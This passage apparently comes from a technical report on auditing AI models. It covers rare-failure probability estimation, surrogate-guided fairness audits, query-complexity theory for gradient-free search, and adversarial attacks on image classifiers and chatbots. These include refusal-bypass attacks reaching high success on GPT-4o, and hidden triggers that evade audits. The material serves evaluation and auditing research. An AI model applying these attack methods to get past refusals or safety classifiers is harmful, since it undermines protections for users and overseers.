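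According to the paper's abstract, RARETRAP can estimate these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. That figure comes from cases that did not need subset simulation. The researchers began every run with 200 random prompts and stopped if at least 20 of them caused the failure, which happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. Those 16 tests used only ordinary random sampling, and the estimated probability of failure in each was at least 10 per cent. For rarer failures, the method took 1,900 to 3,700 queries.

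Those cases still need far fewer queries than random sampling would. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000, and the estimated probability was about one in 3,000. The run took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one failure on average. With 1,000 inputs per set, however, the relative error of such an estimate is at least 17 per cent, before allowing for the similarity of inputs within a chain.

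Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, and its average over five runs fell within the plain sample's 95 per cent interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The method can also stall when many responses have the same score. In one test of Qwen3-14B, the researchers generated each prompt from 100 random numbers instead of 200. The threshold then stayed at 275 tokens from one step to the next, and they reported no estimate after 5,500 queries.

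A more serious limitation is that all these probabilities refer to the invented prompts, most of which are strings of rare characters that no ordinary user would type. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as controlled comparisons rather than estimates of how often the failures occur in use. Even the comparisons are fragile, since changing the small model that supplies the tokens altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

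The same team later tested how much the choice of prompts matters. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) kept subset simulation and the 20,000-token threshold but replaced the fixed formula with a language model that turns random numbers into readable English. Three of the ten estimates, including Qwen3-14B's, stayed within a factor of about two of their earlier values, while others rose or fell by more than a factor of ten.

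| Model | Rare-character prompts | Readable prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | At most 0.001% | At least 1,600 times lower |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 0.21% | 43 times lower |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 0.039% | 24 times lower |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% | 14 times lower |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% | 3 times lower |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.20% | 2 times lower |
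| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% | 6 times higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% | 11 times higher |

With the rare-character prompts, GPT-5.4 appeared about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce an overlong response. With readable prompts, the two were within a factor of 1.6. A regulator who ranked the two models by the original estimates would have been comparing how they respond to gibberish. The figure for OLMo means only that five rounds of subset simulation did not reach a failure. If the chains missed a region where failures are common, the true probability could be higher.

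Al-Lawati and colleagues say that their prompts, though readable, look like generic text from a small language model, with invented product names and sentences that break off, and that the new estimates do not describe real traffic either. Subset simulation can give a fairly precise probability for a population of prompts that the auditor can generate and modify, but nobody has yet built such a population for real chatbot use.

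### SCARCE and the judge's activations

SCARCE, a method by Wang and colleagues, constructs a severity score when none is available. The auditor collects examples of failures and normal behaviour, and a neural network converts each one into a list of numbers. The severity score for a new example measures how close it is to the failures. In a test on handwritten digit images, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation, which overestimated the failure rate by a factor of 2.4, but SCARCE used about one and a half times as many queries.

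For language models, Wang and colleagues took the numbers from the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether a response is unsafe. The audited model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and SCARCE needed only its text. An outside auditor with only black-box access to the audited model could use the same approach, because the activations come from a judge that the auditor runs. Related methods that use the audited model's own activations would need the developer's cooperation.

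SCARCE estimates how often responses fall into a region that contains many failures. It then corrects this estimate using the share of responses in the region that are failures and the share of all failures that the region contains. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. But the reference values came from a limited sample and were uncertain by about 28 per cent either way, so the true error could be much larger.

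Failures were rare overall in this test only because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers, as few as one in 1,000. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so the experiment gives little evidence about failures that are rare even among attacks. The auditor also needs labelled failures from the population under study to make the correction, so an auditor who has never seen a failure cannot make it. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42 per cent. It fell to 2.9 per cent after they refitted the correction with new labels.

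Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability, no matter when the auditor stops. This guarantee limits how much the method can exaggerate a risk, but it allows the estimate to be far too low. An auditor who wants to certify that a model is safe needs protection against underestimates.

### Surrogate models that choose the next query

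An auditor can also use the answers received so far to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the audited model and takes little compute. The surrogate predicts how the audited model would respond to inputs the auditor hasn't sent, and the auditor next sends the inputs for which those predictions are least certain.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to fairness. It audits models that score texts, for example by how likely a comment is to be hate speech, and estimates how much the accuracy of the scores differs between two groups of people. Accuracy here means the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The auditor already has about 50,000 correctly labelled texts and needs queries only to obtain the model's scores.

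The audit starts with a small sample balanced across the groups. The auditor trains two surrogates based on BERT, a small language model. Both must reproduce the scores received so far to within a set tolerance, but one maximizes the gap between the groups and the other minimizes it. The true gap should be somewhere between these two values. The auditor then queries the model on the texts where the surrogates' scores differ most, retrains both surrogates and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

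The researchers tested the method on a hate-speech classifier with a planted gap of about 0.14 and on GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies. They counted the queries needed for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target, and compared the method with random sampling balanced across the groups. They also tested a version that trains the surrogates but doesn't use them to choose queries.

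| Audited model | Target error | Balanced random sampling | Surrogates only | Surrogates choose queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The largest reduction in queries is a factor of 41, for the hate-speech classifier at the stricter target. Fitting the surrogates cuts the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries cuts it by a further factor of about three. For GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the surrogates and works differently, the total reduction is a factor of five at the stricter target and 1.4 at the looser one. The looser target isn't very informative for GPT-4.1-mini, because the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor could have met the target by guessing zero without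 sending any queries.

A real auditor doesn't know the true gap and has to use the range between the surrogates to decide when to stop querying. For the hate-speech classifier, that range contained the true gap more than 95 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini it did so less often, and the method was less accurate than random sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the range as a working guide rather than a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited model differ greatly. The method also requires training surrogates repeatedly in exchange for using fewer queries, which may be a problem for auditors with little computing power.

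These savings don't carry over to rare failures. A difference in accuracy between two groups affects the scores of many ordinary texts, so almost any query provides some information about it. But an auditor looking for a one-in-a-million failure will usually have only passing responses to train a surrogate on.

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) shows that a search can find failures faster when they form a pattern. The researchers trained a classifier on coloured digits, with ten digits and ten colours, and created failures by leaving some of the 100 combinations out of the training data. A language model then searched for the failures with the help of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested input from the results of similar ones. The search was much faster when the researchers had left out every example of one digit or one colour than when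 they had left out ten combinations at random. If red sevens and blue sevens both fail, green sevens are an obvious next test, but when the missing combinations are random, finding one failure doesn't help to locate the others.

Martin and colleagues also applied the method to a system that detects other aircraft from camera images, using 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background and other conditions. This system had no planted failures, and the search again found failures faster when the Gaussian process guided some of the tests than when those tests were random. But the space was small enough to test exhaustively, and the researchers had chosen categories likely to matter, while no such list exists for the prompts a language model might receive.

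### When passing queries carry no information

All these methods work only if near-failures are visible or the results of earlier queries help predict the results of later ones. Extrapolation needs elicitation probabilities that rise smoothly towards the worst prompts. Subset simulation needs a score that rises as queries get closer to failure, and a surrogate needs failures that resemble each other or show up in ordinary responses.

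A hidden trigger that leaves all other responses unchanged violates each of these conditions. The forecast would indicate a safe model, and the chains in subset simulation would move toward higher values of a score unrelated to the trigger. A surrogate trained on passing responses would predict more of them, with growing confidence as the audit continued.

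## What optimization theory says a missing gradient costs

An auditor searching for a failure without gradients has to use queries to find out which changes to the input raise the severity score. Mathematicians call a search that uses gradients a first-order method and one that uses only the function's values a zeroth-order method. For some well-behaved functions, they have worked out how many extra queries a zeroth-order method needs. They minimize the function instead of maximizing it, which is the same task with the sign reversed.

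### Estimating a gradient from values

The simplest approach is the one already described, which changes one input number at a time and takes d + 1 queries. Let δ be a small step, and let eᵢ be the change that adds 1 to the i-th number and leaves the others alone. The slope in that direction is roughly:

(f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x)) / δ

This estimate is slightly wrong if the function curves. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the true slope is 2, a step of 0.1 gives (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1. Measuring on both sides of the point gives (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2, which is exact in this example, but it takes 2d queries.

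A smaller step reduces the error from curvature but magnifies any error in the values. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes this trade-off as unavoidable. If each value is off by up to 0.001, the two-sided slope can be off by 0.01 with a step of 0.1, and by 1 with a step of 0.001.

An auditor can also change all the numbers at once, in a random direction. Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, analyses this estimator:

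g = (d / 2δ) · [f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)] · u

Here u is a random direction of length 1. The estimate takes two queries, however many numbers the input contains.

The function 3x₁ − 2x₂, for example, has gradient (3, −2). At (0, 0) with δ = 0.1, stepping both ways along u = (0.6, 0.8) gives values of 0.02 and −0.02. The factor d/2δ is 10, so the estimate is 10 × 0.04 × u, or (0.24, 0.32), which is far from the gradient. In the direction (0.8, −0.6), the values are 0.36 and −0.36, and the estimate is (5.76, −4.32). The two estimates average to exactly (3, −2) because the directions are at right angles. With randomly drawn directions, the average approaches the gradient as the number of directions grows.

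A single estimate is therefore right on average but very noisy. A random direction in d dimensions captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. The factor d in the formula corrects for this but also magnifies the noise. For a function with a constant slope, the estimates' average squared length is d times the gradient's, or 26 compared with 13 in the example.

### How many queries the search takes

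The best-known guarantees cover functions that are convex and Lipschitz. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a separate dip. A Lipschitz function has a limit on its steepness. Suppose this limit is 1 and the search starts within distance 1 of the lowest point. After T steps, the gap between the value reached and the lowest value is at most about G/√T, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient estimates. Reducing the gap to ε therefore takes about G²/ε² steps.

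With exact gradients, G² is at most 1, so the search takes about 1/ε² steps. With the random-direction estimator, G² can be as large as about d, so the search takes about d/ε² steps of two queries each. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) gives the same comparison and also shows that a search that averages m random directions at each step needs about (1 + d/m)/ε² steps, or roughly (m + d)/ε² queries. Averaging up to d directions therefore reduces the number of steps without adding much to the total number of queries, so an auditor can send the queries in large batches if the developer's rate limit allows.

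A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d is 150,528. If the function's starting value can be at most 1 above its minimum and ε is 0.1, a first-order method takes about 100 steps and a zeroth-order method takes about 15 million queries, ignoring constant factors. At ten queries a second, those queries would take 17 days.

The rate of d/ε² took some time to establish. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), the forerunner of a 2017 article with Spokoiny, Nesterov proved that a random search needs at most about d times as many steps as a gradient method. For functions with sharp corners, this result assumed that the search could measure the exact slope in a random direction. When the search had to estimate the slope from two function values, the factor rose to d².

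The extra factor came from estimators that compare x with a single nearby point. Suppose a function equals the distance from x to its lowest point, and the search is already there. Every nearby value is higher, so a one-sided estimate has length d, and therefore squared length d², and moves the search away from the minimum. Shamir's two-sided estimate is zero because the values on opposite sides are equal. This change alone reduced the required number of queries to d/ε² for functions with corners as well.

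### Why exact values don't remove the factor d

One exact function value can reveal all d numbers in a gradient, so losing access to gradients need not multiply the number of queries by d. Suppose a function is a weighted sum of its inputs and every weight is a whole number from 0 to 9. A query at the point (1, 0.1, 0.01, …) returns a decimal whose digits are the weights in order, and those weights are the gradient. Duchi and colleagues proved that no method can beat d/ε² by more than a constant factor when each pair of values comes from a new random version of the function. For a fixed function with exact values, the best lower bound for randomized methods was min(d, 1/ε²), which is no higher than the bound for methods with gradients.

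Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, supplied the missing factor in July 2026. They proved that any method with at least an even chance of success on every convex function with limited steepness needs at least this many queries, up to a constant:

d · min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

The bound applies even if the method makes random choices and picks each query based on all earlier answers. It matches the best known methods up to logarithmic factors. When ε is larger than 1/√d, which is about 0.0026 for the image, the number of queries grows as d/ε². At higher accuracy, it levels off at around d², or 23 billion for the image. A method Protasov published in 1996 needs roughly that many.

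The proof constructs functions that are hard to minimize. Each one is the largest of k weighted sums:

f(x) = max(a₁·x, a₂·x, …, aₖ·x)

The vectors a₁ to aₖ are hidden and random, and k is roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε². The lowest value of f is usually around −1/√k. Since f(x) is the largest of the products aᵢ·x, it is at least their average, s·x/k, where s is the sum of the hidden vectors. To get close to the lowest value, x must therefore point substantially away from s, so the search has to learn the direction of s.

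Zhang and colleagues then limit how quickly queries can reveal s. The answers so far imply a best guess for s, which starts at zero because every direction is equally likely. The squared length of this guess must reach about k before the search can succeed. One exact measurement of a random vector reveals its component in only one direction out of d, and the trick with decimal digits fails because the hidden numbers aren't restricted to whole digits. The researchers show that each query adds at most about log(k)/d to the expected squared length, even if it also reveals which of the k sums was the largest, so reaching k takes about dk/log(k) queries. Random choices don't help, because a randomized method is a random pick among fixed methods, and all of them do badly on average over these functions.

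The theorem describes how the number of queries grows, and its constants are too small to give a useful count. For the image and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof guarantee at most that two queries aren't enough. The 15 million figure comes from the growth rate with the constants left out, so it isn't a proven minimum. It also applies to the hardest functions of this type. A developer can't cite it as evidence that a particular model would withstand that many queries.

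### Scores that vary from one query to the next

Because a chatbot's responses are random, a severity score based on its text is noisy. This noise matters a great deal when the search compares two nearby inputs, because the true difference between their scores shrinks as the inputs get closer, while the noise doesn't. Duchi and colleagues' rate of d/ε² requires both queries in a pair to share the same random draw, which an auditor usually can't arrange with a chatbot. If the noise is independent, the same researchers show that the number of queries needed can rise to d²/ε², or 2.3 trillion for the image.

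Smoother functions are easier to minimize, but the factor d² remains. In October 2026, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied functions that curve upwards in every direction, with noisy values. They proved that the number of queries grows as:

d² / ε^(β/(β−1))

Here β, which must be above 2, measures how smooth the function is. As β increases, the power of 1/ε falls towards 1. Earlier lower bounds allowed the power of d to fall towards 1 as well, but the new result rules this out. Under a stricter definition of smoothness, the power of d falls to between 3/2 and 5/3. For the image with β = 3 and ε = 0.1, the main formula gives about 700 billion queries.

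Grey-box access can therefore be valuable even without a gradient. An auditor who calculates the score from token probabilities instead of sampled text removes most of the noise, and the number of queries needed can fall from the order of d² to the order of d.

These rates also require the auditor to choose queries in light of earlier answers. If all n queries must be fixed in advance, Loginov and colleagues show that the worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−2(β−1)/(2β+d)). With β = 3 and only 500 dimensions, halving this limit takes about 10³⁸ times as many queries. *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (Akhavan, Louati and Tsybakov, 2026) reports the same contrast, with best rates that depend exponentially on the dimension when the data are not chosen adaptively. A fixed list of test prompts is therefore a very poor way to search for the worst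 input, though it can still be a good way to estimate p. The auditor doesn't have to wait for each answer before sending the next query, however. Loginov and colleagues' method sends queries in large batches, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

### When only a few directions matter

Attacks on image classifiers often succeed with far fewer than 15 million queries. In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain this by arguing that most directions add little to the difficulty of the search. If the effective dimension (the number of directions that matter) is 500, d/ε² falls from 15 million to 50,000.

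| What each query returns | Growth rate | 150,528 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1/ε² | 100 | 100 |
| Exact value | d/ε² | 15 million | 50,000 |
| Value with independent noise | d²/ε² | 2.3 trillion | 25 million |

The figures are for ε = 0.1 and leave out constant factors.

Yue and colleagues measure a function's effective dimension by adding up the sizes of its curvatures in all d directions, at the point where this total is largest. Suppose d is 150,528 and the largest curvature is 1. If all the curvatures are equal, the total is 150,528. If the i-th largest is 1/√i, the total is about 775, and if it is 1/i, about 12.5. If it is 1/i², the total stays below 1.7 however large d is.

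For quadratic functions, the researchers prove that this total can replace d in the number of queries, apart from logarithmic factors. Their guarantee for other convex functions is weaker because it still contains a term of d/ε^(2/7), compared with d/ε^(1/2) in the best earlier result. At ε = 0.1, these terms are 1.9d and 3.2d, so the guaranteed saving is at most a factor of 1.6, even if almost no directions matter. The saving becomes large only at much higher accuracy.

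Yue and colleagues' examples of rapidly falling curvatures come from fitting models to a set of handwritten digits, which is a search over the models' weights. An auditor searches over a model's inputs, where the curvatures could be quite different.

The figure of 50,000 is more reliable if the function is completely flat in all but 500 directions. The auditor doesn't need to know which 500. The random-direction estimator mostly moves the input in ways that don't affect the score, but within the directions that matter, the squared length of its estimates is only about 500 times that of the gradient. This works only if the input can move freely in the irrelevant directions, and pixel values are bounded. An auditor may also want to keep the total change to an image small.

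Alternatively, the auditor can choose a few directions in advance and search only those. A grid of 13 by 13 coloured patches laid over the image is described by 507 numbers, so the theorems, including those for noisy values, apply with d = 507. The search will miss any failure that depends on finer detail.

A related assumption is that the gradient is sparse, meaning that a small number s of the d inputs account for most of its squared length. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) uses this assumption to estimate a gradient with about s · log log(d/s) queries. The method builds on a trick that can be shown with a function of 1,000 inputs, where only input 37 affects the score, with a slope of 2. Raising every input by 0.001 changes the score by 0.002. Raising each input by 0.001 times its position in the list changes the score by 0.074. Dividing the second change by the first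 gives 37, so the auditor finds the right input with three queries. Testing each input separately would take 1,001.

If other inputs also affect the score, they distort the ratio. Qiu and Tong therefore divide the inputs into random groups, so that most groups contain at most one important input. They then repeat the test within each group, narrowing the group as they go. For the image with s = 500, the formula gives about 900 queries per step before constant factors, compared with 150,529 for changing one number at a time.

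Sparsity depends on how the input is described. An image classifier may respond to only a few broad patterns of light and dark, but each pattern involves thousands of pixels. The gradient is spread over those pixels, so a method that looks for a few important pixels will fail. de Vazelhes, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding*, point out that some earlier proofs required the same s inputs to matter everywhere, so the function could depend on only those inputs. They instead limit the search to points with at most k non-zero entries. For smooth functions that curve upwards within that set, the number of queries then doesn't depend on d. In an image audit, this limit would mean changing only a few pixels.

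### What one gradient costs to compute

The comparison so far counts one gradient as one step, but backpropagation takes as much computation as several runs of the model. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) states that a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the function itself, however large d is, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure.

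If a gradient takes five times as much computation as a value, 100 gradients take as much as 500 ordinary runs of the model. The zeroth-order search on the image takes 15 million runs, or 30,000 times as many. With an effective dimension of 500, it takes 50,000 runs, or 100 times as many. So even when few directions matter, a developer could use far less computing power on the audit by providing gradients through an interface than by providing only values.

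Backpropagation needs more memory than running the model because it has to keep the model's activations until it has used them. It also needs a score it can trace back through the model, such as the probability of a particular response. It can't trace a score through a human judge or an outside program that reads the finished text.

### From convex functions to searches for failures

The theorems assume that the input can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest change to text is replacing, adding or removing one token. With the vocabulary of 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's experiments, a 20-token prompt has 965,220 neighbours that differ in exactly one token. Measuring the effect of every replacement would take that many queries, and is the nearest equivalent of measuring the slope in every direction. One gradient approximates all these effects. It therefore appears to reduce the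 number of queries by a factor of d, but no theorem described here proves this for text, and the reduction depends on how accurate the approximation is.

An auditor could instead generate prompts from a list of numbers, as Eshra and colleagues did with 200 numbers in RARETRAP. Setting d to 200 and ε to 0.1 gives only 20,000 queries. But RARETRAP rounds to the nearest token, so a very small change to the numbers usually leaves the prompt unchanged and the estimated slope is zero. A larger change may replace several tokens at once, so the difference in scores is no longer a slope.

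Assuming convexity is a bigger problem. A convex function has no separate dips, but an AI model's severity score can have many peaks, most of them well short of a failure. For non-convex functions, Yue and colleagues guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the function is nearly flat and doesn't curve sharply downward in any direction. In an audit, this could be a prompt that gets a slightly less firm refusal than its neighbours. Qiu and Tong's similar guarantee covers only how small the gradient becomes.

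Finding a function's lowest point can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even with gradients. Suppose a function has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. Dividing each range into five equal parts makes 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. The function is zero everywhere except in one randomly chosen cell, where it falls with a slope of 1 to −0.1 at the centre. A query in any other cell returns zero for both the value and the gradient, so it rules out only that cell. To have a 50% chance of finding the right cell, the auditor needs about 4.9 million queries, with or without gradients. Doubling the number of inputs to 20 raises the number of cells to about 95 trillion.

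Access to gradients helps once a query lands in the dip. The gradient there gives the direction of the centre, and the value gives the distance, so the auditor can go straight to the lowest point. An auditor who sees only values needs about ten more queries to estimate the gradient, which hardly matters after 4.9 million. The factor d applies to these last steps, so it measures the extra queries needed to reach a failure from inside the dip, not the queries needed to find the dip. Hidden triggers are an extreme case of this difficulty in finding the dip.

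Most searches fall between the convex bowl and the single dip. An auditor can start from many random inputs and climb from each of them, in the hope that one is on a slope that leads to a failure. Suppose that one random input in a billion fails but one in 1,000 is on such a slope. The auditor needs about 3,000 starting points for a 95 per cent chance that at least one leads to the failure. If each climb takes as many queries as in the convex case, the totals for ε = 0.1 are:

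| Method | Queries for a 95% chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| Climbing with gradients | 300,000 |
| Climbing with exact values, 500 dimensions | 150 million |
| Random sampling | 3 billion |
| Climbing with exact values, 150,528 dimensions | 45 billion |

Gradients reduce the queries needed for each climb but not the number of starting points. In this example, an auditor without gradients does better than random sampling only if few directions matter. If only one input in a hundred million were on a slope that leads to the failure, climbing with gradients would take 30 billion queries, ten times as many as random sampling.

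## What attack experiments show about queries and gradients

In experiments, researchers have made real image classifiers fail with far fewer queries than optimization theory gives for its hardest functions. A typical experiment starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a change, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the label wrong. Many of these experiments attack Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three numbers per pixel, so d is 268,203. At ε = 0.1, the growth rate d/ε² gives about 27 million queries, while by 2019 an attack without gradients needed 197 on average.

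### How the counts fell for image classifiers

Estimating a single gradient for Inception v3 by changing one pixel value at a time would take 268,204 queries. *ZOO* (2017) made this workable by searching over a coarse colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, stretched to full size, which reduced the number of values to search to 3,072. At each step the attack estimated 128 slopes with two queries each, for at most 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. It made the model mislabel 88.9 per cent of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, succeeded on all of them with changes about a third as large.

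The coarse search missed some failures. It found no wrong label for a photograph of a bagel, but a longer search that moved to finer images in stages made the classifier label the bagel a grand piano after about 3.9 million queries. Without those stages, the search had not succeeded after 5.1 million queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used evolution strategies in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). This method shifts all the pixel values at once in random directions and compares the resulting scores, much like the two-sided estimator that Shamir analysed. They also made the task harder by choosing a target label at random in advance, so only one of the classifier's 999 wrong labels counted as a success. The attack produced the chosen label for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

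Later that year, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) argued in *Prior Convictions* that evolution strategies are close to the best way to estimate a gradient when the attacker knows nothing about it. Using fewer queries therefore required knowing what gradients usually look like. Their new attack used two regularities: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and the gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and counted any wrong label as a success. Evolution strategies failed on 22.2 per cent of the images and took 1,735 queries on average when they succeeded. The new attack failed on 4.6 per cent and averaged 1,117 queries when it succeeded, or 703 on the images that evolution strategies had also solved.

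*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The attack failed on 0.3 per cent of 1,000 images and took a mean of 197 queries, with a median of 24. In the same comparison, the attack from *Prior Convictions* took a mean of 957 queries.

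| Attack on Inception v3 (ImageNet) | What the attacker saw | Task | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | Any wrong label, 150 images | Not reported | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise estimation (2017) | All class probabilities | Any wrong label, 150 images | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Evolution strategies (2018) | All class probabilities | Chosen label, 1,000 images | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
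| Evolution strategies (2018) | Top label and its probability | Chosen label, 1,000 images | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Evolution strategies (2018) | Top label only | Chosen label, 100 images | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Evolution strategies, repeated (2018) | All class probabilities | Any wrong label, 10,000 images | Mean 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Gradient regularities (2018) | All class probabilities | Any wrong label, 10,000 images | Mean 1,117 | 95.4% |
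| Random search (2019) | All class probabilities | Any wrong label, 1,000 images | Mean 197 | 99.7% |

The papers let the attacker change an image by different amounts and measure the change in different ways, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. The averages also leave out failed attacks.

In the three rows with a chosen label, an attacker who saw only the top label needed more than 200 times as many queries as one who saw all the probabilities. To recover a graded score from the labels, the attack had to test 50 slightly altered copies of an image and count how often the label stayed the same. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image classifier that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with the label alone.

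### Why so few queries were enough

The theorems count the queries needed to get within ε of a function's lowest value, but an attack can stop at the first wrong label and can work with a very rough gradient. *Prior Convictions* gave an attack the correct sign of the slope for a random fifth of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. One step in that direction produced a wrong label for more than 60 per cent of the images. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60 per cent of all the signs were right. Over 268,203 pixel values, that makes about 54,000 more small pushes in the right direction than in the wrong one. When d is high, the gradient takes many queries to estimate, but the attacker also has many small changes to add together.

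Knowledge of images and classifiers saved more queries. On the classifier ResNet-50, a version of *Square Attack* that changed scattered pixels took 393 queries on average, while the final version, which changes squares of pixels, took 73. Squares work better because these networks process an image through small square windows. On another classifier, VGG-16, the random stripes that start the attack were enough for at least half of the images, so the median was one query. An attacker with this knowledge faces an easier function than the worst case a theorem allows, and has far fewer than d directions worth trying.

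These classifiers had not been trained to resist attack, but Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked classifiers of handwritten digits that other researchers had trained on adversarial images. Each input has only 784 numbers, but the black-box attack used up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000. One classifier still labelled 88.25 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 88.13 per cent under the best published gradient-based attack. On another classifier, the black-box attack did slightly better than the best gradient-based one.

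Gradients can also mislead an attacker. A gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to an input, and in some models it is near zero or points the wrong way even though a failure is nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. When Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the size of the change in a different way, one of the digit classifiers appeared fairly robust to a gradient-based attack, still classifying 59.8 per cent of the images correctly after 100 runs. A single run of their own attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, reduced this to 16.7 per cent. An auditor with the weights can run both attacks, so this result supports using more than one method rather than withholding gradients.

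The low query counts for ordinary classifiers also depend on how common the failures are. Random search found a small change that produced a wrong label for 99.7 per cent of the photographs it started from. Almost every starting point was therefore on a slope that led to a failure, compared with only one in 1,000 in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion failure. The image experiments measure how many queries a search needs to climb such a slope once it has found one, but they provide little evidence about how long it takes to find one when slopes are rare.

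Recent models that answer questions about images often return only text, which makes it harder to search for a successful attack. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked ten such models using 57 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 1,000 queries. They allowed larger changes to the images than the earlier experiments did. Their search succeeded on 35.1 per cent of the images with GPT-5 mini, 26.3 per cent with Claude Opus 4 and 5.3 per cent with the weakest model, a small version of Qwen.

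Starting the search from images designed to fool other, openly available models raised the success rate to 80.7 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 64.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Most of the success on GPT-5 mini came from the starting images, which fooled it 71.9 per cent of the time without any search. For Claude Opus 4, the starting images alone worked only 31.6 per cent of the time, so the search queries roughly doubled the success rate.

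### Why gradients help less with text

Replacing a token is a large change, so a gradient often predicts its effect badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that a well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps to choose 20 tokens and sends the model 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 in all. Without the gradient, the attack would have almost a million possible swaps to test at each step. Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

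A black-box attack can use another language model to propose inputs, which gives it a large advantage over the searches in the theorems. The proof that a search without gradients needs about d/ε² queries assumes that every direction is equally likely at the start. For text, this would be like treating every string of tokens as equally promising. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can start with inputs that are much more likely to work than random strings.

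An attacker can also learn about one model from another. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, found that refusals usually depend on a small part of the prompt and that different models tend to refuse the same prompts. The rank correlation between models was often close to 0.9. Some of that agreement is expected, because the test combined harmful and harmless prompts, and any two safety-trained models should agree on most of those. But the attack based on these findings reached 90 per cent success with over 70 per cent fewer queries than competing attacks, and succeeded on 84 per cent of requests to GPT-4o with 25 queries each. In the theory's terms, the effective dimension of these refusals is low, and an attacker can learn much about the important directions without querying the target.

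Some low query counts leave out the queries used to train the attack. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program that reduced text classifiers' accuracy to about 2 per cent within 20 queries per text. Those 20 queries don't include the ones used to train the program against the same classifiers. An auditor would have to count the training queries too, although they could add few queries per text in an audit of many texts. For chatbots, the researchers trained the program on an openly available safety classifier instead of the target. It then used fewer queries than an established model-guided attack in all six tests and was more successful in four.

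### Gradients, model-guided search and human testers on the same targets

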